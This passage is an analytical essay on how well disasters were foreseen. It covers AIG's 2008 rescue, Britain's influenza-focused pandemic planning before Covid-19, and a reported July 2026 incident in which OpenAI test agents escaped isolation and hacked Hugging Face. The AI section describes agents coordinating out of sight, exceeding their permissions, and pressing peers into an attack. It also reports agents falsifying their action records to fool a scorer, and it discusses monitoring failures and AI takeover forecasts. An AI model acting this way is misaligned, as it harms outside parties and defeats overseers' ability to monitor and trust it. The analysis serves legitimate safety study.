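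Cassano was partly right, though. The Federal Reserve's company paid only 47% of face value for the CDOs in 2008, a much bigger discount than write-downs of 12% would seem to justify. The two companies made a combined profit of $9.5 billion. But when the company that bought the CDOs sold what was left of them, mostly in 2012, buyers still paid only about half of face value. Prices that were low only because of panic should have recovered more than that, although the better debts may already have been repaid by then. McDonald and Paulson conclude that AIG had a solvency problem as well as a shortage of cash. The solvency problem was clearest at the life insurers. Eight of the eleven largest would have ended 2008 with negative capital without money from the rescue.

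### Swaps or securities lending?

Most accounts of AIG's fall are about the swaps. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission writes that the failure to provide for falling prices "would prove fatal". McDonald and Paulson think the securities lending programme deserves about as much attention. By their figures, AIG lost at least $21 billion on the lending and more than $30 billion on the swaps. At least $58 billion of the government's help, nearly a third of the total available, went to problems caused by the lending.

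The losses suggest that the swaps were the main cause, but AIG needed rescuing on September 16 because it was running out of cash, and in the last few days its securities lending used up more cash than the swaps did. Between Friday, September 12, and Monday, September 15, AIG handed over only about $0.65 billion in extra collateral on its swaps, although the demands rose by far more. On the Monday alone, it paid $5.2 billion to securities borrowers. AIG had been disputing collateral calls on the swaps for over a year, but it had little to dispute when a bank returned the bonds it had borrowed and wanted its cash back.

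Even so, the swaps had already taken nearly $19 billion that AIG could otherwise have used to repay those borrowers. AIG might have survived the run without the swaps, but it would still have owed $12.4 billion on the day of the downgrade even if it had never had the lending programme. Both bets lost money for the same reason, and each made the other harder to survive, so there is probably no good answer to which of them brought AIG down.

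### Who foresaw AIG's fall?

Buffett deserves the most credit because he described the collateral spiral five years before it happened. A company that took him seriously would have refused to sign contracts like AIG's or kept enough cash to honour them. He was less accurate about how the spiral would start, which he described as a downgrade that might have nothing to do with derivatives. At AIG, falling prices led to collateral calls more than a year before the final downgrade, and losses on the swaps helped cause that downgrade.

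His prediction of a chain reaction is harder to judge because AIG was rescued. McDonald and Paulson estimate that if AIG had gone bankrupt, none of the six banks to which it owed the most collateral would have lost more than 8% of its equity, so the direct losses alone would not have caused any of them to fail. But to restore their balance sheets by selling assets, the six would together have had to sell $312 billion worth in a market that was already collapsing.

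Neither Buffett nor Rajan could easily have named AIG. Its 2006 annual report uses the term "CDO" twice and gives no details of the swaps, and the company first told the public about the dangerous ones in August 2007. *Enron-o-Mania and the Insurance Industry* (2002), published by Schiff's Insurance Observer, did single out AIG, saying that many people regarded it as a "black box", but that was a complaint about being unable to see the mechanism.

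Rajan explained why a company would make a bet like AIG's and used selling default guarantees as his example, but in that example the disaster is the default itself. He deserves more credit for predicting the wider crisis, in which banks ran short of cash much as he had feared. The people who warned about house prices were right about the cause of AIG's losses and about the downturn, but their forecasts gave no reason to expect that an insurance company would be among the first to need rescuing. The economists who expected a dollar crisis were right only that something would go wrong.

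AIG's executives and trading partners had the best information because they had read the contracts. On the day Goldman made its first collateral call, it also bought its first protection against AIG's bankruptcy, which would pay $100 million (Truthout). This is the earliest sign that anyone was preparing for AIG itself to fail, though Goldman had the advantage of knowing that it was about to ask AIG for $1.8 billion. By August 2008 the mechanisms were no longer secret. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reproduces a list of six concerns about AIG from that month, including losses from securities lending and the extra collateral that AIG would have to post after a downgrade.

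None of the earlier warnings mentioned securities lending. If AIG had avoided derivatives, as Buffett advised, its life insurers could still have lent out their bonds and invested the cash in mortgages. A company-wide limit on real estate holdings, which came to almost four times AIG's equity, would have reduced both risks.

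## Britain's influenza plan and Covid-19

From 2005 until Covid-19 arrived in early 2020, the British government consistently ranked a pandemic as the country's most serious civil emergency risk. It had a national strategy, stockpiles and a history of exercises, and many people in Britain and abroad thought the country was among the best prepared in the world. But nearly all of this preparation was for influenza, and Covid-19 is caused by a coronavirus, which belongs to a different family of viruses.

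The public inquiry into the pandemic, chaired by the former judge Heather Hallett, published its first report in July 2024. Hallett (2024) wrote in *Module 1 report* that the UK "prepared for the wrong pandemic". That is true, but Britain was also poorly prepared for an influenza pandemic, and some of what went wrong in 2020 would have gone wrong in one too.

### The planning figures

The government planned around "reasonable worst-case scenarios", which officials meant as demanding but plausible tests of a plan, not as predictions. For human diseases it had only two, an influenza pandemic and an outbreak of some other new disease. The table shows how many deaths officials assumed in each. The 2017 figures are from the Cabinet Office's public *National Risk Register Of Civil Emergencies* (2017), and the others are from classified assessments that Hallett later published.

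| Year | Influenza pandemic | Other emerging disease |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101 to 1,000 |
| 2017 | 20,000 to 750,000 | up to 100 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

In the 2019 assessment, influenza kills 4,100 times as many people as the other disease. Officials also thought influenza was more likely. When Matt Hancock became health secretary in 2018, they told him that the chance of an influenza pandemic was 3% in any given year, because there had been three in the twentieth century.

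The low figures for other diseases were based on SARS (severe acute respiratory syndrome), a coronavirus disease that spread from China in 2002 and 2003. Britain had one confirmed case and no deaths. The government's advisory committee on dangerous pathogens called another outbreak of that kind likely, but added that "beyond that no estimate of likelihood or impact" was possible, a caution that the figure of 200 deaths does not reflect.

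The two columns also rest on different assumptions. Officials assumed that no countermeasures would work against influenza, but that health workers would contain an outbreak of the other disease, at least in 2019, by tracing each patient's contacts. Part of the gap between 820,000 and 200 therefore reflects the assumed response rather than the diseases themselves.

Covid-19 killed more than 200,000 people in Britain, despite lockdowns and vaccines. The influenza scenario was roughly right about the size of the disaster. But Covid-19 was a new disease other than influenza, and the scenario for that kind of disease was too low by a factor of about a thousand.

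### The 2011 strategy

Britain's only national pandemic plan was the Department of Health's *UK Influenza Pandemic Preparedness Strategy 2011*. Its central assumption was that nobody could stop the virus, either abroad or in Britain, and that planners could not rely on local measures even to "buy time". Planners assumed that up to half the population would fall ill and up to 2.5% of those people would die if no treatment worked. They told local services to prepare for 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths, possibly within 15 weeks.

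Much of the rest of the plan followed from that assumption. Influenza usually takes only two or three days to cause symptoms, so one round of infections quickly follows another. According to the modelling planners used, cutting air travel to Britain by 90% would delay the peak by only one or two weeks, and cutting it by 99.9% might delay it by two months, so they had no plans to close the borders. They did not expect to ban large gatherings, which they thought helped morale, and schools would mostly stay open. People with symptoms would stay at home, and everyone else would carry on as normally as possible.

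The main treatment was two stockpiled antiviral drugs, Tamiflu and Relenza. Taken within two days of the first symptoms, they shorten the illness by half a day to a day, and planners hoped they would also prevent some complications and deaths. A vaccine would take at least four to six months, too long to help in the first wave.

This was a coherent plan for influenza, and it was more careful about the unknowns than its later reputation suggests. The plan stated that influenza spreads mainly by touch and in droplets from coughs and sneezes, but that fine airborne particles might matter more than scientists had thought. It also noted that people with few or no symptoms might pass the virus on. It suggested that others could adapt it to a disease such as SARS, though its example was an outbreak in health care settings. Officials later summed up this hope as "ready for flu, ready for anything".

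### How Covid-19 differed

People with Covid-19 can infect others a day or two before they feel ill, and some never feel ill. Asking people with symptoms to stay at home does not stop either group from spreading the virus. This undermined the assumptions about SARS even more. SARS patients were most infectious once they were seriously ill, usually in hospital, so health workers could end an outbreak by finding and isolating the sick. Covid-19 was a close relative of SARS but spread more like influenza. Hallett writes that neither of the two plans covered it.

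Covid-19 also spread through the air, in particles small enough to float across a room. The 2011 strategy distinguished between surgical masks, which stop large droplets, and respirators, which fit tightly and filter out fine particles. Staff were to wear respirators for procedures likely to produce fine particles, such as putting a tube down a patient's throat. If patients release the virus simply by breathing, staff on ordinary wards need respirators too, and ventilation matters more than cleaning surfaces. One of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's main findings in March 2026 was that the first guidance on infection control was flawed because it assumed that people caught the disease by contact (Irish Times, *UK’s NHS ‘teetered on brink of collapse’ during Covid pandemic, inquiry finds*, 2026). Planners had recorded doubts about airborne influenza more than eight years before the pandemic, but these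 had not changed the rules on who should wear masks or respirators.

Covid-19 takes about five days on average to cause symptoms, roughly twice as long as influenza, which gives contact tracers more time to reach people before they infect others. People can spread the virus before they have symptoms, which removes some of that extra time, but the case against trying to contain Covid-19 was still weaker than for the influenza in the plan.

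Planners also thought children and fit young adults might be at greater risk than older people, who could have some immunity left from earlier strains. The risk of death from Covid-19 instead rose steeply with age.

### What carried over

The stockpiled antivirals, Tamiflu and Relenza, were useless against Covid-19 because they block an enzyme that influenza viruses need and coronaviruses do not have. The stockpile is a clear example of a measure that protects against only one mechanism.

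Plans for coping with large numbers of sick people carried over better, because many of the practical problems are the same whatever the virus. Officials had drafted an influenza pandemic bill, and in March 2020 Parliament passed a version adapted to the coronavirus. The 2011 strategy gave people at clinical risk and front-line staff priority for a vaccine, and the government gave priority to broadly the same groups when it had a Covid-19 vaccine.

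Masks, gloves and aprons protect against many infections, so the stockpile of protective equipment should have been useful against more than influenza. Sir Christopher Wormald, the health department's most senior official, told the Inquiry that the country as a whole never ran out, but that some places ran short and staff there had to use the wrong equipment. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 5 'In Brief' summary*, published in July 2026, is harsher, describing the stockpile as inadequate and the governments of the UK as "wholly unprepared" to buy more equipment quickly.

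Public Health England, the agency then responsible for infectious diseases, could develop a test for a new virus but could trace contacts for only a few hundred cases. Its chief executive said it had never planned to do mass testing or tracing. The government had to build both from scratch during the pandemic. After the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, the National Health Service (NHS) had set up four centres for dangerous airborne diseases, with two beds each.

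Britain had even less to use at its borders. In November 2019 the health department agreed to a programme that included emergency plans and quarantine facilities at ports, but the work was unfinished when the pandemic began. Planners had decided that delaying a pandemic's arrival by up to two months was not worth the cost. In early 2020, a two-month delay would have been very useful to a government trying to build a testing system.

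Hospital capacity is different, because more beds and staff would help in any pandemic. The NHS ran at full capacity every winter and was short of staff, which would have been just as dangerous if the virus had been influenza.

Having few measures between advice and compulsion, the government ordered people to stay at home on March 23, 2020. The 2011 strategy included no such order. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at the University of Edinburgh, called lockdown an "ad hoc public health intervention contrived in real time". Better preparation might not have prevented lockdown, since many other European countries locked down too, but officials could at least have worked out beforehand when to use it and what harm it would do.

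### Alice and Cygnus

The government had rehearsed both an influenza outbreak and a coronavirus outbreak in 2016. In February, officials held Exercise Alice, which simulated an outbreak of MERS (Middle East respiratory syndrome), a coronavirus disease that is deadlier than Covid-19 but spreads less easily. The scenario began with three patients in hospital and grew to 50 confirmed cases with about 650 contacts.

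The participants asked how South Korea had handled its MERS outbreak the year before, when it quarantined about 17,000 people. They discussed isolating people in hotels, restricting the movement of people without symptoms, and whether isolation should be compulsory. The exercise ended with a list of 12 actions, three of which would have been valuable in 2020:

- develop a test for MERS, with a plan for expanding capacity
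- write a briefing paper on the South Korean outbreak
- compare the costs and benefits of quarantine and voluntary isolation

The health department never assigned the actions to anyone. Officials partly completed some of them, but not the briefing paper or the work on quarantine. The Local Government Association, which represents English and Welsh councils, first heard of Exercise Alice in 2022.

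Exercise Cygnus followed in October 2016. It dealt with influenza and was much larger, with more than 950 participants over three days, according to Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2017). Participants started in the seventh week of an imaginary pandemic, with up to half the population affected and 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. By then it was too late to practise stopping the virus. The report concluded that Britain's preparations were "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic".

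A committee chaired by the prime minister, Theresa May, discussed pandemic influenza in February 2017. It agreed that officials should plan for pandemics with different characteristics, consider asking non-essential workers to stay at home, and look at "more radical measures" to control spread. The board set up to improve preparedness had none of these in its work plan, and it did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019.

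Hallett found that nobody in the health department or Public Health England had considered the two exercises together and asked how to slow a new disease that could cause a pandemic. Alice covered containment on a small scale, and Cygnus covered a pandemic that nobody tried to contain. Officials had most of the relevant information between them, as researchers had with the ozone hole, but the officials worked in the same few organisations.

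The advice also dated from well before 2016. An exercise during the SARS outbreak in June 2003 had stressed contact tracing, quarantine, border checks, protective equipment and spare hospital capacity. That year Philip Mortimer, a former head of virology at Britain's public health laboratories, warned against assuming that SARS was unlikely to return or that another outbreak would be controllable. He recommended local laboratories, contact tracers and isolation beds, and cautioned against relying too heavily on mathematical models of disease.

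### Disease X and South Korea

The World Health Organization (WHO) took a different approach in its list of diseases that most urgently needed research. In 2018 it added *Disease X*, a placeholder for an unknown infection that might cause the next pandemic. This is a *residual category*, an entry for anything not named elsewhere on the list. The list also named SARS and MERS but left out influenza, because vaccines for it already existed. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) counts Covid-19 as a Disease X.

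A placeholder for an unknown disease protects people only if it leads someone to prepare. The most useful preparation of this kind was the *vaccine platform*, a method of making vaccines in which most of the product stays the same and scientists insert genetic instructions for a piece of the new virus. They can test the method and learn to manufacture the product before they know which disease they will need it for. Oxford researchers had already tested a MERS vaccine on volunteers, using a modified chimpanzee virus as the carrier. When Chinese scientists published the new coronavirus's genetic sequence in January 2020, the Oxford team put one of its genes into the same carrier. Companies did much the same with messenger RNA. Britain began vaccinating the public on December 8, 2020, eleven months after the sequence was published.

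Scientists knew which protein to target largely because they had studied SARS and MERS, so naming specific coronaviruses helped, as did planning for an unknown "Disease X". Britain invested little in other open-ended research of this kind. Between 2009 and January 2020 it committed about £3.8 million to nine "hibernated" studies, which researchers design in advance and start when an outbreak begins.

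After its 2015 outbreak of MERS, a closer precedent for Covid-19 than influenza, South Korea added spare hospital beds for isolation and built a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly. Public Health England, by contrast, had said in January 2017 that it was unlikely to turn to private laboratories. When Covid-19 arrived, South Korea quickly found and isolated people who might spread it. By the end of 2020 the disease had killed fewer than 1,000 people there and more than 70,000 in Britain, which has a population about 30% larger. Preparation probably explains a substantial part of the difference, though it can't explain all of it.

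South Korea had not foreseen Covid-19 either. It had prepared for another coronavirus after a damaging outbreak, and its precautions also helped against Covid-19 because laboratories and isolation rooms are useful against many infections. Britain had experienced only one case of SARS, three of Ebola and a mild influenza pandemic in 2009, which Hallett thinks gave the government a false sense of security.

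### Was it reasonable to plan for influenza?

Influenza had caused every pandemic on the government's list for the previous hundred years, and experts throughout the West considered it the greatest threat. Hallett agrees that it was, and still is, the greatest risk. Katharine Hammond, who ran the office that produced the risk assessments, said it lacked the capacity to plan for several kinds of pandemic. Any government has to choose which threats to prioritise, and one that had neglected influenza in favour of coronaviruses would have struggled to defend that choice if an influenza pandemic had come first.

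This argument supports ranking influenza first, but it does little to justify leaving out every other pandemic. On the government's figures, a 3% yearly chance of 750,000 deaths comes to an average of 22,500 deaths a year. If a pandemic of some other disease were only a tenth as likely and just as deadly, it would still cause an average of 2,250 deaths a year. That is more than ten times as many as if the 200-death outbreak in the 2019 assessment happened every year. So even if influenza was by far the most likely pandemic, the government would still have had strong reasons to prepare for others.

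SARS and MERS had made a coronavirus pandemic foreseeable, so Hallett rightly rejects the claim by some witnesses and government departments that Covid-19 was a black swan. Preparing for such a pandemic did not require a separate plan for every virus. Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser during the pandemic, told the Inquiry that what matters is having "generic capabilities", such as testing, that work against many diseases.

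Hancock argued that planning for the wrong virus was a much smaller mistake than the "flawed doctrine" of dealing with a pandemic's effects instead of trying to prevent them. He had been responsible for the strategy since July 2018, so he had an interest in saying this, but Cygnus partly supports him. A severe influenza pandemic would have overwhelmed the same hospitals.

The two mistakes were connected, though. Planners gave up on stopping the virus largely because influenza spreads so fast, and they may have been right about influenza. For a disease like SARS, they already assumed that contact tracing would work. If they had imagined such a disease causing a pandemic, they would have had to ask how many contact tracers and laboratories they would need.

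In 2022 the UK government added more general pandemic scenarios to its risk assessment, and in March 2026 it replaced the 2011 strategy with one for pandemics in general. The government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) highlights a "disease X" pandemic before any other risk.

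## The OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026

Writers on AI safety had warned since at least 2002 that an AI system might escape from the computers where its developers kept it. In July 2026 a large group of AI agents escaped from a test at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by running commands on a computer. The damage was limited, so this was a warning event and not a catastrophe. The case is still useful because one of its investigators published a list of what she had got wrong beforehand.

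### What happened

The two main accounts, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), came out on August 26. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote the second with the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The three spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment apart from free use of its models for their analysis.

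The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent is told about a weakness in a program and has to use it to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the *flag*. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on these tasks in the second week of July. Each was supposed to work alone, without internet access. OpenAI left out some of the safeguards it uses in its public products because it wanted to measure how capable the models were. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and nearly all the others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

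Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. On July 8 an agent with an impossible task left a request for help where other agents could read it. Others answered, and the exchange grew into a message board. By the end of July 13 about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files there. Agents also got onto the internet, where one of them found working login details for Hugging Face accounts on July 10. By the next afternoon agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. About 700 agents took part in the attack.

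Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion and announced it on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. By then, some agents had turned to OpenAI's internal research systems, but no alert reached OpenAI's security team until July 19.

*The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, by the security company Recorded Future, summarises the damage. Hugging Face recovered traces of about 17,600 actions, most of which had failed. The agents gained administrator access to some internal systems and got into some of the company's source code. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered its public models, datasets or software. The only customer content they reached was five datasets, apparently connected with hacking tests.

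### What the early texts foretold

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made the most general of the early forecasts in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers counteracted this. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running and has more resources, so even an AI with a harmless goal could do harm.

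In 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote much of the early work on AI risk, argued against proposals to keep an AI in sealed hardware with only a text channel to its programmers. He said an AI smarter than humans would talk someone into letting it out. He played the AI in two chat sessions with volunteers who had resolved to keep him in, and both let him out. He kept his method secret and called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

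Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) added hacking. According to a reading-group summary, *Superintelligence 8*, Bostrom listed hacking and social manipulation among six abilities that would matter to an AI trying to take control of the world. Hacking would let the AI steal hardware and money and escape human control. In his main scenario, an AI improves itself until it far exceeds human ability, pretends to be cooperative while it prepares, escapes if it needs to, and then strikes.

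These forecasts match the events of July 2026 only in part:

| | Early forecasts | July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What escapes | Typically one AI, far more intelligent than people | About 1,200 agents running on two models |
| Way out | Persuading a human, or hacking | Hacking |
| Purpose | A long-term goal | A passing score on a test |
| Attitude to humans | Deceives them until it is strong enough to win | Little effort to deceive them |
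| Harm | Humanity loses control of its future | Limited damage at a few companies |

As the early writers had warned, an AI system got out of confinement and did things its developers had forbidden, and the trouble started inside a developer's own systems. Their forecasts of escape gave no dates, so nobody can check their timing. The forecasts can't be judged on size either, because they were about much more powerful systems.

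It was better than a lucky guess, because some of their reasons applied. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began to collect access, information and credentials that might be useful to the group. This is close to what Omohundro meant by acquiring resources. His prediction about self-protection was less accurate. Agents volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own chances on the test, and several of those runs ended early as a result. Omohundro wrote about systems with goals of their own, and these agents started out with separate tasks, so his prediction does not clearly cover a group protecting itself.

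Yudkowsky's 2002 mechanism, in which an AI persuades a person to let it out, was wrong for this incident. A developer guarding against this would limit who could talk to the AI and train those people to resist persuasion. Those precautions would not have helped in July 2026, because no human let the agents out.

Yudkowsky (2006), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, gives a reason to expect partial foresight about AI in particular. He imagines a friend driving him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. He can't predict the turns, but he can predict that they will arrive at the airport. Similarly, it can be easier to predict what a capable system will bring about than how it will do it. The analogy fits July 2026 fairly well if the destination is a passing score. Unfortunately, people planning precautions usually need to know how the system will reach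 its goal.

### A model grades the forecasts

In August 2026 Luke Muehlhauser tried to find out how prescient the early AI safety writers had been. He had run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which supported Yudkowsky's work, in the first half of the 2010s. He gave Claude, a model made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, four documents: Omohundro's paper, Yudkowsky's 2006 chapter, Bostrom's book and a 2013 conversation in which Muehlhauser took part. He asked how accurate each one was and which of its claims were most clearly false.

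Muehlhauser summed up the gradings of Yudkowsky's chapter and Bostrom's book in the same words, saying that each had the shape of the problem mostly right and the shape of the technology mostly wrong. Of Omohundro, he said that some of the drives had now appeared, although AI systems were not built as Omohundro had expected. Claude's main conclusion about the 2013 conversation was that Yudkowsky was both the most wrong and the most prescient person in it.

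The exercise is weak evidence. A model did the grading, and Muehlhauser wrote that he had not vetted the results, though he told the model to check its work for mistakes. He chose the documents from the community he was asking about and did not grade any sceptics from the same years for comparison. Another participant in the 2013 conversation, Dario Amodei, later co-founded the company that makes Claude. The verdict on the technology is still easy to believe, because hardly anyone in 2006 expected advanced AI to come from language models trained on huge amounts of text.

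The grading also doesn't specify how much of the problem an author has to get right. "An AI will pursue its goal in ways its makers did not want" describes the break-in, but it also describes a game-playing program, reported by OpenAI researchers about ten years earlier, that circles to collect points instead of finishing a race. A broad enough description makes the break-in unsurprising, as it does the Deepwater Horizon blowout.

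### What Ajeya Cotra had wrong

Ajeya Cotra, one of the two METR staff members on the investigation, had thought about AI risk professionally for years and had read OpenAI's first statement before she started. She later listed five things she had been very wrong about.

The first was the scale. She knew more than one model was involved, but she assumed a few agents had broken out separately, one agent had started several helpers, or the test was designed for groups. She did not expect about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another.

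Her second mistake was about messaging. The agents had several places to communicate with each other, including the main board and a less busy one that had appeared about five hours earlier. She had seen reports that agents were "leaving notes" for each other, but thought this might be a garbled reference to the summaries that agents write for themselves during long tasks.

Third, she thought the agents had attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to their tests, but most of the agents were looking for information about how the test was scored.

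The fourth surprise was how much the agents helped each other. They did work that didn't help with their own tasks. Some recruited agents that had nearly used up their budgets, pressing them to try experiments that might spoil the recruits' own results. One agent coordinated much of the work and, while it was active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. But OpenAI also quotes a message in which one group of agents complained that another agent was blocking their work and had ignored their requests to pause.

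The last was tampering with records. Before this incident, Cotra and her colleagues had not seen agents make sophisticated efforts to cover up misbehaviour. On the second-to-last day of the investigation, they found that agents had been working hard on ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained false entries, all of them apparently small tests. In every case the investigators saw, the agents' written reasoning was about deceiving the automated scorer, not people. But human investigators read the same records, so false entries meant for the scorer could mislead them too.

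Cotra's list is unusual because people seldom write down what they had expected. She was filling gaps in an incomplete public account of a break-in that had already happened, not forecasting one. She assumed what was already familiar, such as a few agents, a main agent with helpers, and the theft of answers. NASA's satellite team did something similar in 1984, when a very low ozone reading looked to them like a broken instrument. An expert was this wrong about the mechanism days after the public announcement, so forecasters working years ahead could hardly have described it in detail.

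### Why the agents attacked

OpenAI (2026) gave the first public explanation on July 21, writing that the models had broken in to obtain test solutions from Hugging Face's database. Journalists repeated this explanation. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, for example, described models hacking a company "to steal the answers". This was a sensible guess, because in the publicly known cases of cheating from about six months earlier, an agent working alone typically opened an answer file it was not supposed to see or edited the tests so that its work passed.

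METR found that the agents already had the answers. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They had also read the research paper about ExploitGym, however, and concluded from it that the scorer would check two things:

1. whether the agent had submitted the right flag
2. whether the agent had obtained it by using the intended weakness

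An agent with an impossible task could not honestly pass the second check, so the group looked for ways to fool the scorer. That required knowing how the scorer worked. The agents hoped that records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face would show them, and the attack grew out of that search. ("Hoped" and "concluded" here describe the reasoning that agents wrote out as they worked, which the investigators could read.)

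OpenAI's version of the test did not include the second check. An agent could have submitted its flag in the first few hours and passed. OpenAI confirmed that the hacking did not improve the agents' scores.

A forecaster who knew exactly what the agents were trying to achieve would still have missed this route, because it depended on the agents' false belief that an obstacle was in their way. To get around it, they took a long detour through another company's servers. The driver in Yudkowsky's analogy, by contrast, is supposed to know the way to the airport.

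The two August accounts differ somewhat on the motive. OpenAI still calls looking up solutions online "a primary driver" of the incident, while METR and Redwood write that the attack seemed primarily aimed at learning about the scorer. The accounts are partly compatible, since some agents did look for solutions, particularly early on, and OpenAI also reports that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had the right flag, because of what they believed about the scorer. METR and Redwood's explanation seems better for the attack itself, since many of the agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution to steal.

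That conclusion rests on evidence that is hard to check. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to read them. Redwood Research acknowledges that the copies made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and that the investigators could not rule out deliberate deception. The investigators could not run experiments on the research model behind most of the activity, and their investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

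The right precautions depend on the agents' motive. If agents are after the answers, a developer should guard the answers better. If they are stuck on impossible tasks and guessing at the scoring, it helps more to remove the broken tasks and give agents an acceptable way to stop. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models before the incident, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among them. It now plans to reward models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

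### Predicted danger or poor security?

Some commentators saw the incident as an old prediction coming true. *The Hugging Face Incident*, published on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten before the August reports, compares the agents to the "paperclip maximizer", a hypothetical AI that is told to make paperclips and converts the whole world into them. Critics had argued that this story was obsolete because language models only imitate human writing. The article replies that companies also train models to complete tasks, which teaches the models to pursue success at those tasks, sometimes in ways nobody intended. It concludes that "none of this is conceptually new or surprising".

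The same article assumes that the agents wanted the answer key, and raises the possibility that the unreleased model had been using GPT-5.6 Sol as an assistant. The investigation supported neither guess. The article correctly explained why a model might break rules to pass a test, but it was wrong about what these models were doing, even though its author found the event unsurprising.

*What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the think tank the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), makes a similar claim, backed by a better record. In 2025, IST ran two exercises about losing control of an AI at a leading laboratory. They showed that monitoring and response lagged well behind what the models could do, and monitoring was among the things that failed in July 2026. IST places the incident at level 2 on a scale from 0 (normal operation) to 5 (a fundamental breakdown of control).

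Recorded Future sees the break-in mainly as a failure of governance. In its view, the agents used familiar hacking techniques, although they chained them together without human help and much faster than people could. It was more worried that OpenAI had removed safeguards without adding strict isolation, live monitoring and automatic shutdown to compensate. Recorded Future sells security services, so it has a commercial interest in this diagnosis, but OpenAI's own account largely supports it. An internal team had noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. The leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know about the board. They closed one route, rebuilt the affected system and accidentally wiped the board in the process. Testing resumed, and by July 8 agents had built another board.

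OpenAI prefers the term "warning shot". Marcus Hutchins, a security expert, told Straight Arrow (*Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*) that the company's first statement was "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". OpenAI sells powerful models and has something to gain from describing them as dangerously capable, but it also had a good deal to lose by admitting that it had missed its own agents' attack for more than a week.

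Poor security explains how the agents got out, but not why they attacked a company unrelated to their assignment. According to Redwood Research, 533 agents were active on the board during the main attack, and more than 90% quickly joined in. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought the group's research would be useful and because they were inclined to help their peers. A few refused. One agent stopped because it had no authorisation, then went ahead when another agent, which had no authority to give permission, posted "GO".

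However, the behaviour depended heavily on the setting. OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise its surroundings during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the public ChatGPT's instructions and software. This favours the governance reading, because OpenAI could have made such behaviour much rarer in the test but did not.

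Other organisations had similar trouble that summer, so the behaviour was not peculiar to one OpenAI model. Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and reported three incidents in which its Claude models had got into the real systems of outside organisations. It had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left them connected. Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 17 unauthorised actions by agents in its own tests, 15 of them by a Claude agent. But IST points out that all these tests also ran with some safeguards off, no live monitoring and some route to the internet.

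In the most serious British case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. This was closer to Yudkowsky's 2002 mechanism, persuading humans, than anything at Hugging Face. Persuasion is therefore a real mechanism, though it played no part in the larger Hugging Face incident. Similarly, the ozone chemistry described in 1974 was real but did not cause the ozone hole.

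The most defensible reading is that a danger people had described for two decades arrived in a mild form, and that ordinary security lapses allowed it. Cotra goes further. Her personal view is that, compared with the cheating publicly known six months earlier, the incident was more than halfway to a full AI takeover. The incident itself shows less, since the agents had no evident plan beyond their tests, and METR and Redwood did not examine whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

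OpenAI also had earlier evidence about how well its tests were isolated. IST reports that, by OpenAI's account, previous models had met the same obstacle and stopped trying. Another internal model took about an hour to find a way out of its test environment so that it could publish its results on a public site, although it had been told to post them only in a company chat. As with the foam that fell from the shuttle's tank, the earlier harmless incidents were weak evidence about what would happen when a more capable model faced the same barriers.

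The most useful precaution would probably have been one that did not require predicting how the break-in would happen. OpenAI already used software to scan its models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct during many training runs, but not during these tests. OpenAI estimates that the version in use by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. By then it had improved its monitoring with the incident in mind, so the version available in early July might have done less well.

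## What the six cases share and where they differ

Several people forecast each of the six disasters, some better than others. The table covers one forecast, or one group of similar forecasts, for each case, and "right" in the table means roughly right.

| Case and forecast | Cause | Mechanism | Place and time | Size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ozone hole: chemists' models, 1974 to 1985 | Right | Wrong | Both wrong | Wrong |
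| September 11: official warnings and aviation security plans, 2001 | Right | Wrong | Place wrong, time right | Wrong |
| Columbia: the tile study, 1990 | Right | Wrong | Place wrong, time not stated | Right |
| AIG: warnings about house prices, up to 2006 | Right | Not stated | Place not stated, time right | Not stated |
| Covid-19: Britain's influenza plan, 2011 to 2019 | Wrong | Wrong | Place right, time not stated | Right |
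| Hugging Face: early texts on AI escape, 2002 to 2014 | Right | Wrong | Place right, time not stated | Not stated |

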